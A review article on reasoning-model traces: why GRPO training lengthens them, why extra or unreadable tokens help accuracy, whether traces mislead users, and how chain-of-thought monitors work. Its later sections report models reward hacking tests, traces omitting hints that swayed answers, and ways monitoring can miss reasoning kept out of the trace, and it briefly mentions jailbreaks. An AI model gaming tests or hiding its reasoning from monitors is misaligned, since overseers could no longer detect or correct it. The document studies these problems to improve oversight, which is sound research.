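$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,n_i}\right)$$

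*G* is the number of responses in the group, and *n*ᵢ is the length of response *i* in tokens. The ratio *ρ* is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated the response. Each token in response *i* therefore has a weight of *A*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ.

Suppose half the responses in a group are right, so every wrong one has an advantage of −1. Each token then receives a penalty of 0.01 in a wrong response of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens.

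*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a bias towards long wrong answers. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more tokens to penalize, and in this example the penalties do total 1 for both responses. But the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over the tokens. To discourage both responses equally, training must give every token the same weight, whatever the response's length. Dividing by length discourages the long response ten times less than the short one.

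The bias matters most after a model makes a mistake it can't recover from. Short and long continuations then both fail, so equal weights would on average leave their relative frequency unchanged. GRPO's weights instead make the long ones more common relative to the short ones. The effect reverses for right answers, because each token of a short right answer gets a larger reward. The bias should therefore make wrong answers longer and right answers shorter.

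### What Dr. GRPO changed

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a corrected method called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO.

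With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly, while Dr. GRPO prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy. The bias therefore seems to cause some of the growth, but not all. Because the researchers removed both divisions at once, the comparison can't show exactly how much of the effect came from dividing by length.

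It is also unclear whether R1-Zero's training contained this bias. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and doesn't divide by its length, so DeepSeek may have used a version without the bias. The evidence for the bias is stronger in open-source attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. The researchers examined five public implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, and all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not.

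R1-Zero's responses also fit the bias poorly. On 500 MATH questions, wrong responses averaged 1,039 characters in the base model and 8,206 in R1-Zero. Right responses also became about eight times longer, though the bias alone should have shortened them. However, training that lengthens wrong responses might also lengthen right ones, since the same parameters produce both.

### Equal credit for every token

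*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kambhampati's group, looks for the cause in a more basic feature of the training. It starts from the way researchers describe text generation as a series of decisions, in which each token is an action and the reward comes only at the end. Much of reinforcement learning is about working out which actions deserve credit for a result, such as which moves won a chess game. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, whether it is part of a decisive step or a stray "hmm".

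Samineni and colleagues therefore argue that GRPO amounts to a kind of filtered fine-tuning. A program marks each of the model's responses right or wrong, and training makes the tokens in right responses more probable and those in wrong responses less probable. They tested filtered fine-tuning, the simpler method, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The trained model scored 76.4% on school arithmetic problems, compared with 78.2% with GRPO, and 65.9% on the number game Countdown, compared with 71.4%.

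On Countdown, right answers grew only slightly under GRPO, while wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. When the researchers trained the model only on right answers, its right and wrong responses stayed about equal in length, which supports the idea that penalties on wrong answers drive the growth. Harder problems among those still missed late in training may explain some of the growth, but probably not all of it, because wrong answers also became rarer in the model trained only on right ones. The experiment limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so it is weak evidence about traces as long as R1-Zero's.

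Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to equal credit combined with the division by length. Kambhampati and colleagues repeat the argument but mention only that training divides the final reward equally among the tokens. That could mean giving every token the full advantage or giving every token an equal fraction of it. Only the second procedure makes a token's weight depend on the length of the response. For a response of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of 1, each token would get 1 under the first procedure and 0.001 under the second.

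*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that giving every token the full advantage is correct on average, because when the only reward comes at the end of a response, every token has the same reward still to come. Dr. GRPO gives every token this equal credit and has no length bias, so equal credit alone doesn't explain the growth. It may help explain why padding survives, because if a passage doesn't affect the answer, rewarding the answer doesn't train the model to remove it.

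### Problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues attribute longer traces to problems the model fails to solve. They used PPO to train a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on four Olympiad problems, which they chose because the model always failed them. Its reward was a constant −0.5. The responses still grew longer, and the loss (the quantity that training minimises) fell as they did.

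In PPO, a setting called *λ* controls how quickly credit for the final reward fades with distance from the end of the response. At the common value of 0.95 it shrinks by 5% per token, so nearly all the penalty falls on the last part of the response, and the total is much the same for long and short ones. Averaging over all *T* tokens then gives approximately:

$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

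*R* is the reward minus the reward that a second network predicted. If *R* is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000, because it is averaged over length, as in the five PPO implementations.

Under this formula, the loss falls whenever responses get longer, so the falling loss doesn't prove that training caused the growth. It is more telling that responses grew even though none of them succeeded, because the model can't have learned from these problems that longer reasoning leads to right answers.

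Kambhampati and colleagues cite this work against DeepSeek's interpretation of R1-Zero. But DeepSeek used GRPO, in which every response to a problem gets an advantage of zero if all of them are wrong. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest this was because only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained, and that penalty is smaller for short responses. In GRPO, then, wrong answers can directly lengthen traces only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

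Responses don't always grow longer, even when the model fails most attempts at its training problems. Fatemi and colleagues also trained on small sets of competition problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time on average. As accuracy rose, responses became shorter with both algorithms.

### When longer traces help

Even an unbiased algorithm will lengthen responses if longer ones succeed more often. Suppose a model generates eight short responses to a problem, of which two are right, and eight long ones, of which four are right. The mean reward is 0.375, so in Dr. GRPO each right response has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The advantages of the short responses add up to −1 and those of the long ones to +1. Training will therefore make long responses more common, because they are right more often. Fatemi and colleagues accept that a model may reach the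 right answer simply by continuing its trace, and that training then reinforces this.

Researchers can deliberately change the length of responses to test whether it affects accuracy. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to improve instruction-tuned models by rewarding longer responses. The responses became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed.

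Fatemi and colleagues gave the distilled model a second round of PPO training on eight maths problems. Its average response across four test sets fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The accuracy gain came entirely from science questions, where the model improved by 12.5 points. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on all three sets of maths problems.

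Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, provide better evidence on both sides. They first followed questions that a model already answered correctly every time at the start of training. GRPO gives every response to such a question an advantage of zero, yet the responses still grew longer. Words such as "wait" and "however" also became more common on easy problems, and even more so on hard ones. The researchers infer that habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones. Since the model could already answer the questions they followed, the longer responses can't be a sign that it was learning to solve them. The same kind of spread might explain why R1-Zero's correct answers also grew longer.

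They then developed a method that applies only when every response in a group is correct. It cuts off the excess from any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's mean. The shortened response usually loses its final answer and therefore its reward, which teaches the model to avoid such length. Wu and colleagues trained three distilled R1 models this way, limiting each response to either 4K or 8K tokens (about 4,000 or 8,000) during training. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

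| Model size | Before this training | 4K limit | 8K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0% (15,498) | 43.1% (3,342) | 52.2% (5,151) |
| 7 billion | 55.1% (13,088) | 54.8% (2,958) | 62.6% (4,903) |
| 32 billion | 72.4% (10,299) | 65.3% (2,622) | 73.2% (4,151) |

With the 8K limit, the models did better than before on all four sets of maths problems with less than half the tokens, so much of the original length was unnecessary for that level of accuracy. Some of the improvement must come from the extra training, however, so the comparison between the two limits is more informative about length. The 8K limit produced longer traces and higher accuracy than the 4K limit in all 12 combinations of model and problem set. For the largest model, the 4K limit lowered accuracy on the examination by 7 points compared with the original.

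Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that methods for shortening traces really overtrain a model on a particular range of problems. These results can't rule that out because the training and test problems were all mathematical. Fatemi and colleagues' results are some evidence against it, since training on eight maths problems also shortened answers to science questions without making them less accurate.

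How long a model's traces need to be also depends on its training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 54.7% on five sets of maths problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but only 28.5% with a limit of 3,000. A model of the same size trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% within the shorter limit, close to the distilled model's accuracy with the longer one.

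Traces can grow during training without any gain in accuracy, so growth alone is not evidence of better reasoning. Even if a quirk of the training formula caused the growth, the extra text could still be useful. The model may sometimes find the right answer because it wrote more, and training will then reinforce what it wrote.

When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's runs, both length and accuracy jumped. This is the most direct evidence that at least part of the extra length was useful by then, since the old limit had probably been cutting off some runs that would have succeeded. To measure how much was useful, DeepSeek would have to repeat the training with an unbiased algorithm and several different limits.

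## Other explanations of why the extra tokens help

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens raise accuracy, so they need an explanation other than humanlike thinking. They offer one that they call speculative. They compare a trace to text that a user adds to a prompt to get a better answer. The difference is that the model has learned to add the text itself.

### Learned prompt augmentation

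For a task *T*, the group supposes that there is some added text *PA*, a "prompt augmentation", that makes a correct answer more likely:

$$\exists\,PA:\quad \Pr(\text{correct} \mid T + PA) > \Pr(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

"Let's think step by step" is a simple prompt augmentation that works for many tasks. The best augmentation may depend on both the task and the model, and it need not make sense to a person. Training teaches the model to produce a suitable augmentation for each task.

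Many kinds of text satisfy this inequality. If *T* asks for 17 × 24, the added text could be a correct calculation (340 + 68 = 408), the bare answer, or a string of symbols that happens to make the model write 408. A trace can therefore satisfy the inequality, and so be useful, without being a real calculation.

A user's addition can also contain new information, but a model generates its trace from the task and what it has already learned, with some randomness. The hypothesis therefore needs a further explanation of why the trace helps. The trace might help the model recall something, give it more computation, or store results for later steps.

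The hypothesis could be tested by searching for additions with accuracy as the only guide. If readability is irrelevant, the search should sometimes find unreadable additions that work as well as readable traces. As future research, the 2025 version of the paper proposes training one model to write additions for a second model, with a reward based only on the second model's accuracy.

The group also points to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training, because some contain strings that people can't interpret. These show that unreadable text can change what a model does. But the model may already have been able to give the forbidden answer, so jailbreaks don't show that such text can help it solve a problem it would otherwise fail. The swapped-trace experiments are more relevant to the hypothesis, because in them the unhelpful-looking text accompanied higher accuracy.

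Kambhampati and colleagues also describe training on checked answers as gradually building the checking program's verdicts into the model. That would explain why reasoning models have improved most where programs can check the answers. It doesn't explain why a trained model does better with a trace than without one, because the same verdicts could train it to answer directly.

### Approximate retrieval

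Kambhampati gave Quanta Magazine a more specific working hypothesis, that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace fills the context with text that makes a useful continuation more likely. He compares this to mumbling to jog your memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter.

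If he is right, accuracy should depend on how closely a problem resembles the training examples, and text on the right topic should help even when its details are wrong. Some earlier results fit these predictions. Models learned nearly as much from traces with half their digits randomized as from intact ones, and small arithmetic models did worse on problems longer than those in training.

However, a model that had learned an imperfect procedure would also do worse on longer problems. If it got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake, it would complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing problems that need the same number of steps but differ in how common they are in the training data. The Quanta article reports no direct test of the hypothesis.

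The article also describes an OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. The model can't have retrieved a complete solution if none existed. Kambhampati's account allows for this because he thinks models can combine learned pieces into a result. But retrieval becomes harder to distinguish from reasoning as the pieces get smaller and the combination gets newer.

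### Extra computation from filler tokens

Researchers can isolate the effect of extra computation by replacing the trace with meaningless *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test with rows of dots up to the length of the longest sampled trace. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that the dots in that test brought no benefit.

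Pfau and colleagues suspected that the early tests had used the wrong problems, or models with the wrong training. They chose a problem called 3SUM, in which a model must say whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify because their first digits add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million such problems. On lists of 12 items, it was right 100% of the time with dots. A model without dots was right only 66% of the time, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long.

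The dots can help because the model can use them all at once:

1. At each dot, one layer adds up a different pair of items.
2. The next layer checks whether a third item would bring that pair's sum to zero.
3. At the answer position, the model checks whether any of the dots found a match.

To confirm that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

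The model needed special training to do this. Half its training examples had dots, and the other half had traces that listed the sums of the pairs. When the researchers trained models only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without dots. They also replaced the lists of sums with traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most working that people write out. In eight of nine runs, the models then did not benefit from dots.

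Some much larger models now benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning to write traces. They put filler between the question and the answer, and included five example problems that also contained filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

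| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek-V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Solve a system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

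Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help. The effect also varies between models. Qwen3 480B, for example, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues then looked for intermediate results in the activations at the dots. If DeepSeek-V3 had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for instance, these would be 74, 6 and 80. Across many such problems, the first number appeared at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

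To test whether the model used these activations, researchers copied the cached keys and values at the dots from one problem to another. With 100 dots, the first problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second problem. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer. The activations at the dots therefore affected the model's answers, although the dots themselves contained no information about the problem.

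So extra computation can improve answers without meaningful text. This supports the critics' view that useful work can happen outside the words, but it doesn't show that models use ordinary traces the way they use dots. Brauer and colleagues compared the two on systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread across more positions. When the model wrote out a solution, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

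### Why some problems need written results

A model can pass a result from a high layer back to the lower ones only through the next token, for example by writing the result as a number. A dot can't carry the result because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

Most language models are transformers, a type of layered network. Pfau and colleagues summarise a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, without intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the circuits don't grow too quickly in size. Writing enough intermediate steps takes a transformer beyond this class, but adding dots doesn't, unless their number grows extremely fast with the length of the problem.

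A standard example is composing permutations, which means working out the combined effect of several rearrangements. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE, and a model has to give their order after six swaps.

| Step | Swap the cups in positions | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | BCEDA |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | DCEBA |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | DECBA |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | EDCBA |

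If the model writes down the order of the items after each swap, the next step needs only that order and the next swap. A list of 1,000 swaps takes more steps than a shorter list, but each step is no harder.

Without writing anything, the model has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For *n* swaps, this takes the following number of rounds, rounded up:

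$$\log_2 n$$

That is 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no method with a fixed number of layers works for five or more cups.

One of Kambhampati's arguments for approximate retrieval, which he gave to Quanta Magazine, is that the way language models are trained makes describing a solution step by step before giving it much harder for them than guessing it. A long list of swaps is a counterexample, because guessing the final order is harder than working through the swaps step by step.

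The theory shows what a transformer could do with suitable parameters, but training may never produce those parameters. The theorem also concerns problems of unlimited length, and large models have dozens of layers, so it doesn't prove that R1 needed a written trace for any particular competition problem.

### Useful results that people can't read

Kambhampati and colleagues write that no theory causally connects the meaning of intermediate tokens to the solution, beyond the fact that added tokens change the probabilities of later ones. The theory of serial computation goes further, since it implies that for a long enough list of swaps, the tokens must carry information about intermediate results and can't be replaced with dots.

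But the information need not be in a form that people can read. Five cups can be in 120 different orders. If we list these alphabetically and number them from 1 to 120, the trace above becomes:

```
25  31  36  90  96  120
```

These numbers contain the same information as the six orders. A model could learn to use them even if the numbering were arbitrary, but a reader without the list couldn't follow the trace. The critics' statement about meaning is therefore right for a human reader but too strong for the model. Merrill, who worked on both the theorem and the filler experiments, told Quanta Magazine that there's "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

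Stored results also can't explain every gain from extra tokens, because the maze models trained on swapped traces didn't take their paths from the traces. Extra tokens can evidently help in several ways, and the mix of these ways may differ between models and problems.

A model might not even need words for its intermediate steps. In 2024, Hao and colleagues described Coconut, a method for reasoning in continuous vectors. At each intermediate step, the software feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input instead of picking a token. A vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more information than a token. The vector also re-enters at the lowest layer, so the model can build on earlier results without writing any text. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the method as evidence that intermediate content can help without being readable.

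Later work tested more directly whether such content can store results. Brauer and colleagues report that another team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks and found that its written intermediate results had a causal role. The model could also store those results in trained "latent" tokens that contained no words.

These methods show that readable words aren't essential, but they involve special training. An ordinary reasoning model has to pass its results through words, whose usual meanings it learned in pretraining. To use a private code, it would have to learn that too, and outcome-based training would favour the code only if it led to more correct answers. A model may still drift away from ordinary usage, because this training doesn't reward readability.

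### Whether readable traces cost DeepSeek accuracy

R1-Zero did drift somewhat, by mixing English and Chinese. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kambhampati and colleagues write that it performed better than the more readable R1. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lets readers check this claim, because it gives scores for each stage of R1's development. The table shows percentage scores on five of the tests. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high school students, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

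| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after fine-tuning on example traces | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final R1 beat R1-Zero on three of these tests and did worse on the other two, so R1-Zero was not better overall. R1 also did better on the other programming tests in DeepSeek's table.

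After its first fine-tuning, R1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. This gap looks like the strongest support for the critics' claim, but this version of R1 had only imitated a few thousand examples, while R1-Zero had completed its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to the small number of examples.

It is fairer to compare R1-Zero with R1 after R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which included the reward for keeping to one language. At that stage, R1 was still behind on AIME, CNMO and GPQA-Diamond, level on MATH-500 and well ahead on LiveCodeBench. But the amount of training still differed, as DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU hours to train R1-Zero and 41,000 to train R1, excluding the time spent creating the example traces. R1-Zero's runs could also be twice as long towards the end. Either difference might explain R1-Zero's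 lead on the harder maths and science questions.

DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The model's traces kept to one language with the reward and became increasingly mixed without it. Accuracy was about the same on maths and slightly lower with the reward on coding. This is better evidence that the reward reduces accuracy than the comparison between R1 and R1-Zero, because the researchers changed only the reward. However, the reduction was small and may be different in a larger model.

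The change was also smaller than a move from a private code to English. DeepSeek based R1's example traces on R1-Zero's own and had DeepSeek-V3 translate them into the language of the question, which could be Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the raw traces may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", which is close to the critics' view. But the raw traces mixed English and Chinese, which someone who knows both languages can read, so the episode is weak evidence of how well a model would do with traces that nobody can read.

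## What people infer from traces: user trust and safety monitoring

Users read traces mainly to judge whether an answer is right, and developers read them mainly to check whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. Many researchers assume that traces tell them something about how a model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. In medical AI the share was 38%, though based on only 42 papers.

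Kambhampati and colleagues argue that traces create false confidence. In support, they write that people who see a trace or a summary are more likely to accept wrong answers than people who see only the answer. They cite an experiment by three members of their group, but its results don't support this claim.

### How often people accepted wrong answers

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. They saw four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek-R1 and judged whether each answer was right, earning 25 cents for every correct judgement.

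The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the question and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full trace, GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The table gives percentages.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
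|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Answer and trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Answer and summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

People who saw the trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased the acceptance of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the figure in the last column, which was highest when people saw only the answer. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging an answer alone. If so, the trace gave them useful information. Their judgements were right 60.4% of the time with the trace and 53.8% without it, so the abstract's description of traces as "persuasive but not informative" is too harsh.

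The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so even if all the judgements were independent, two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The trace could have raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points undetected. Two-sided arguments appeared to lower it by 7 points, but that difference could also be due to chance.

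False trust also depends on how often the model is right:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-q)\,w}{(1-q)\,w + q\,r}$$

Here *q* is the share of the model's answers that are right, and *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. The researchers set *q* at 0.5 so that accepting everything would be a bad strategy. If the model were right 90% of the time and *r* and *w* stayed the same, false trust would be 9.1% with the answer alone and 7.4% with the trace.

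Another result gives the critics better support. After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. The published figures imply a much smaller gap in accuracy, with about 55% of the answers in the first group right and 44% in the second. But because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, accepting an answer may have made them more likely to call its trace helpful.

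Participants also found the one-sided arguments the most helpful, rating them helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's traces. Another model had written those arguments without seeing how R1 reached its answers, so people's feeling that they understand a model's process is a poor sign that an explanation is faithful.

The session took about 20 minutes, which left at most two and a half minutes per problem. R1's traces can run for pages, so many participants probably skimmed them. The researchers also didn't vary what they called the trace, so the experiment can't show whether a neutral name would make people more careful.

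Palod and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general knowledge questions. This finding is closer to the position paper's claim, but the explanations weren't reasoning traces.

### Which traces people can follow

The position paper's other study of readers, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), compares traces that help a model learn with traces that people can understand. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the CoTemp questions about events in time, using R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short, correct template traces generated by a program. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three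 of the four models.

They then recruited 25 people for each type of trace and asked them to rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the ratings.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Template traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Ease of following the steps | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental effort needed | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

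The paper calls these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.46, so they are presumably averages. R1's traces ranked last on every measure of comprehension but still scored above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that readers found them more tiring than incomprehensible. The questions were simple enough for lay people, so R1's traces for hard mathematics might have scored lower.

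Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the traces that help models most are the ones people find hardest to read. That is true of these four types of trace, but they also differ in length, style and author. A long trace gives a model more text to learn from and a person more text to get through, so length alone could produce both results. To test whether readability reduces accuracy, researchers would need to compare traces of equal length that contain the same steps. Bhambri and colleagues also didn't measure trust, so their study can't show that anyone was misled.

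### What a monitor needs from a trace

Kambhampati and colleagues extend their warning about user trust to safety monitoring. They don't want monitoring to depend on traces without better evidence that the tokens match the model's internal computations.

The best-known case for monitoring traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They describe an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. For example, models that exploit flaws in a test have often written something like "Let's hack" in their traces. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete and that a monitor will miss some misbehaviour, but argue that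 a trace can still be a useful extra safeguard.

A monitor needs only a signal that predicts behaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and its trace gives this away half the time. The monitor flags all of those traces and, by mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. Then:

$$P(\text{misbehaviour} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 20\%$$

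A flag raises the estimated probability of misbehaviour to about 20 times what it was, so the trace is well worth a person's time to check. If the monitor doesn't flag a trace, the probability falls only from 1% to about 0.5%, which is little reason to feel safe. Korbak and colleagues also warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety when a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

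Safety monitoring doesn't require the trace to resemble human thought or describe every computation. The developer can measure how often the monitor is right, which an ordinary user can't do with a single answer. So even if traces mislead users, that wouldn't show that monitors fail.

The critics' demand for evidence about internal computations still has some force, because a correlation can disappear when conditions change. If a trace reveals bad behaviour only because the model imitates people who write down their plans, further training might remove that habit without changing the behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues expect that outcome-based reinforcement learning could make traces less readable over time. Korbak and colleagues list the same risk, but the two groups draw different conclusions from it. The critics treat pleas to protect a "fragile" connection as a near admission that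 it may be illusory, although a connection that exists now could also be easy to lose.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces might be informative. The first is necessity. Some tasks, like the long list of swaps, force a transformer to write down intermediate results, and they argue that pretraining inclines it to write them in ordinary language. The second is propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Necessity is the more reliable reason, because a model that stopped writing down intermediate results could no longer do those tasks. But it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace. The rest could stay in the activations, and some harmful actions may take hardly any reasoning.

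### Hints a trace doesn't mention

The main evidence that traces leave things out comes from experiments with hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned using it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. They concluded that monitoring traces can help developers notice bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

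These figures show that a trace is not a complete list of what influenced the answer. It is less clear whether every omission makes a trace unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test treats a trace as unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention the hint, as if everything a model computes could be told as a step-by-step story. This objection is reasonable in some cases. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option A and find a sound argument for it, and the trace might then report that argument correctly. But a reader who wanted to know why the model chose A would still be missing an important part of the explanation.

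Simple hints are also a hard test for a monitor, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without any intermediate steps. In 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked at harder cases by giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using it.

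The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues mostly measured whether models tend to disclose what influenced them, while METR's finding concerns whether models need to write out their reasoning to complete a task. A model may say nothing about a professor's opinion and still have to write out the steps for decoding a complicated clue. For safety, METR's result is encouraging about harmful plans that require a lot of reasoning, but it gives little reassurance about harmful choices that take only one step.

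### Scoring monitorability

Researchers have since developed tests that score the monitor's success and don't require the model to mention a particular fact. In a paper from OpenAI presented at ICML in 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace how this changed the model's behaviour.
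- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and check whether the monitor can tell which route the model took.
- Outcome-property tests look for a known feature of the result, for example that the model cheated on a programming test instead of solving the problem.

*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) summarises the score they use:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

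TPR is the share of misbehaviour cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The invented monitor above would score 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0, and one that decided by coin toss would score 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, which makes models easier to compare. But a developer also has to know how common it is, because that affects the share of flags that are wrong, which is four in five for the invented monitor.

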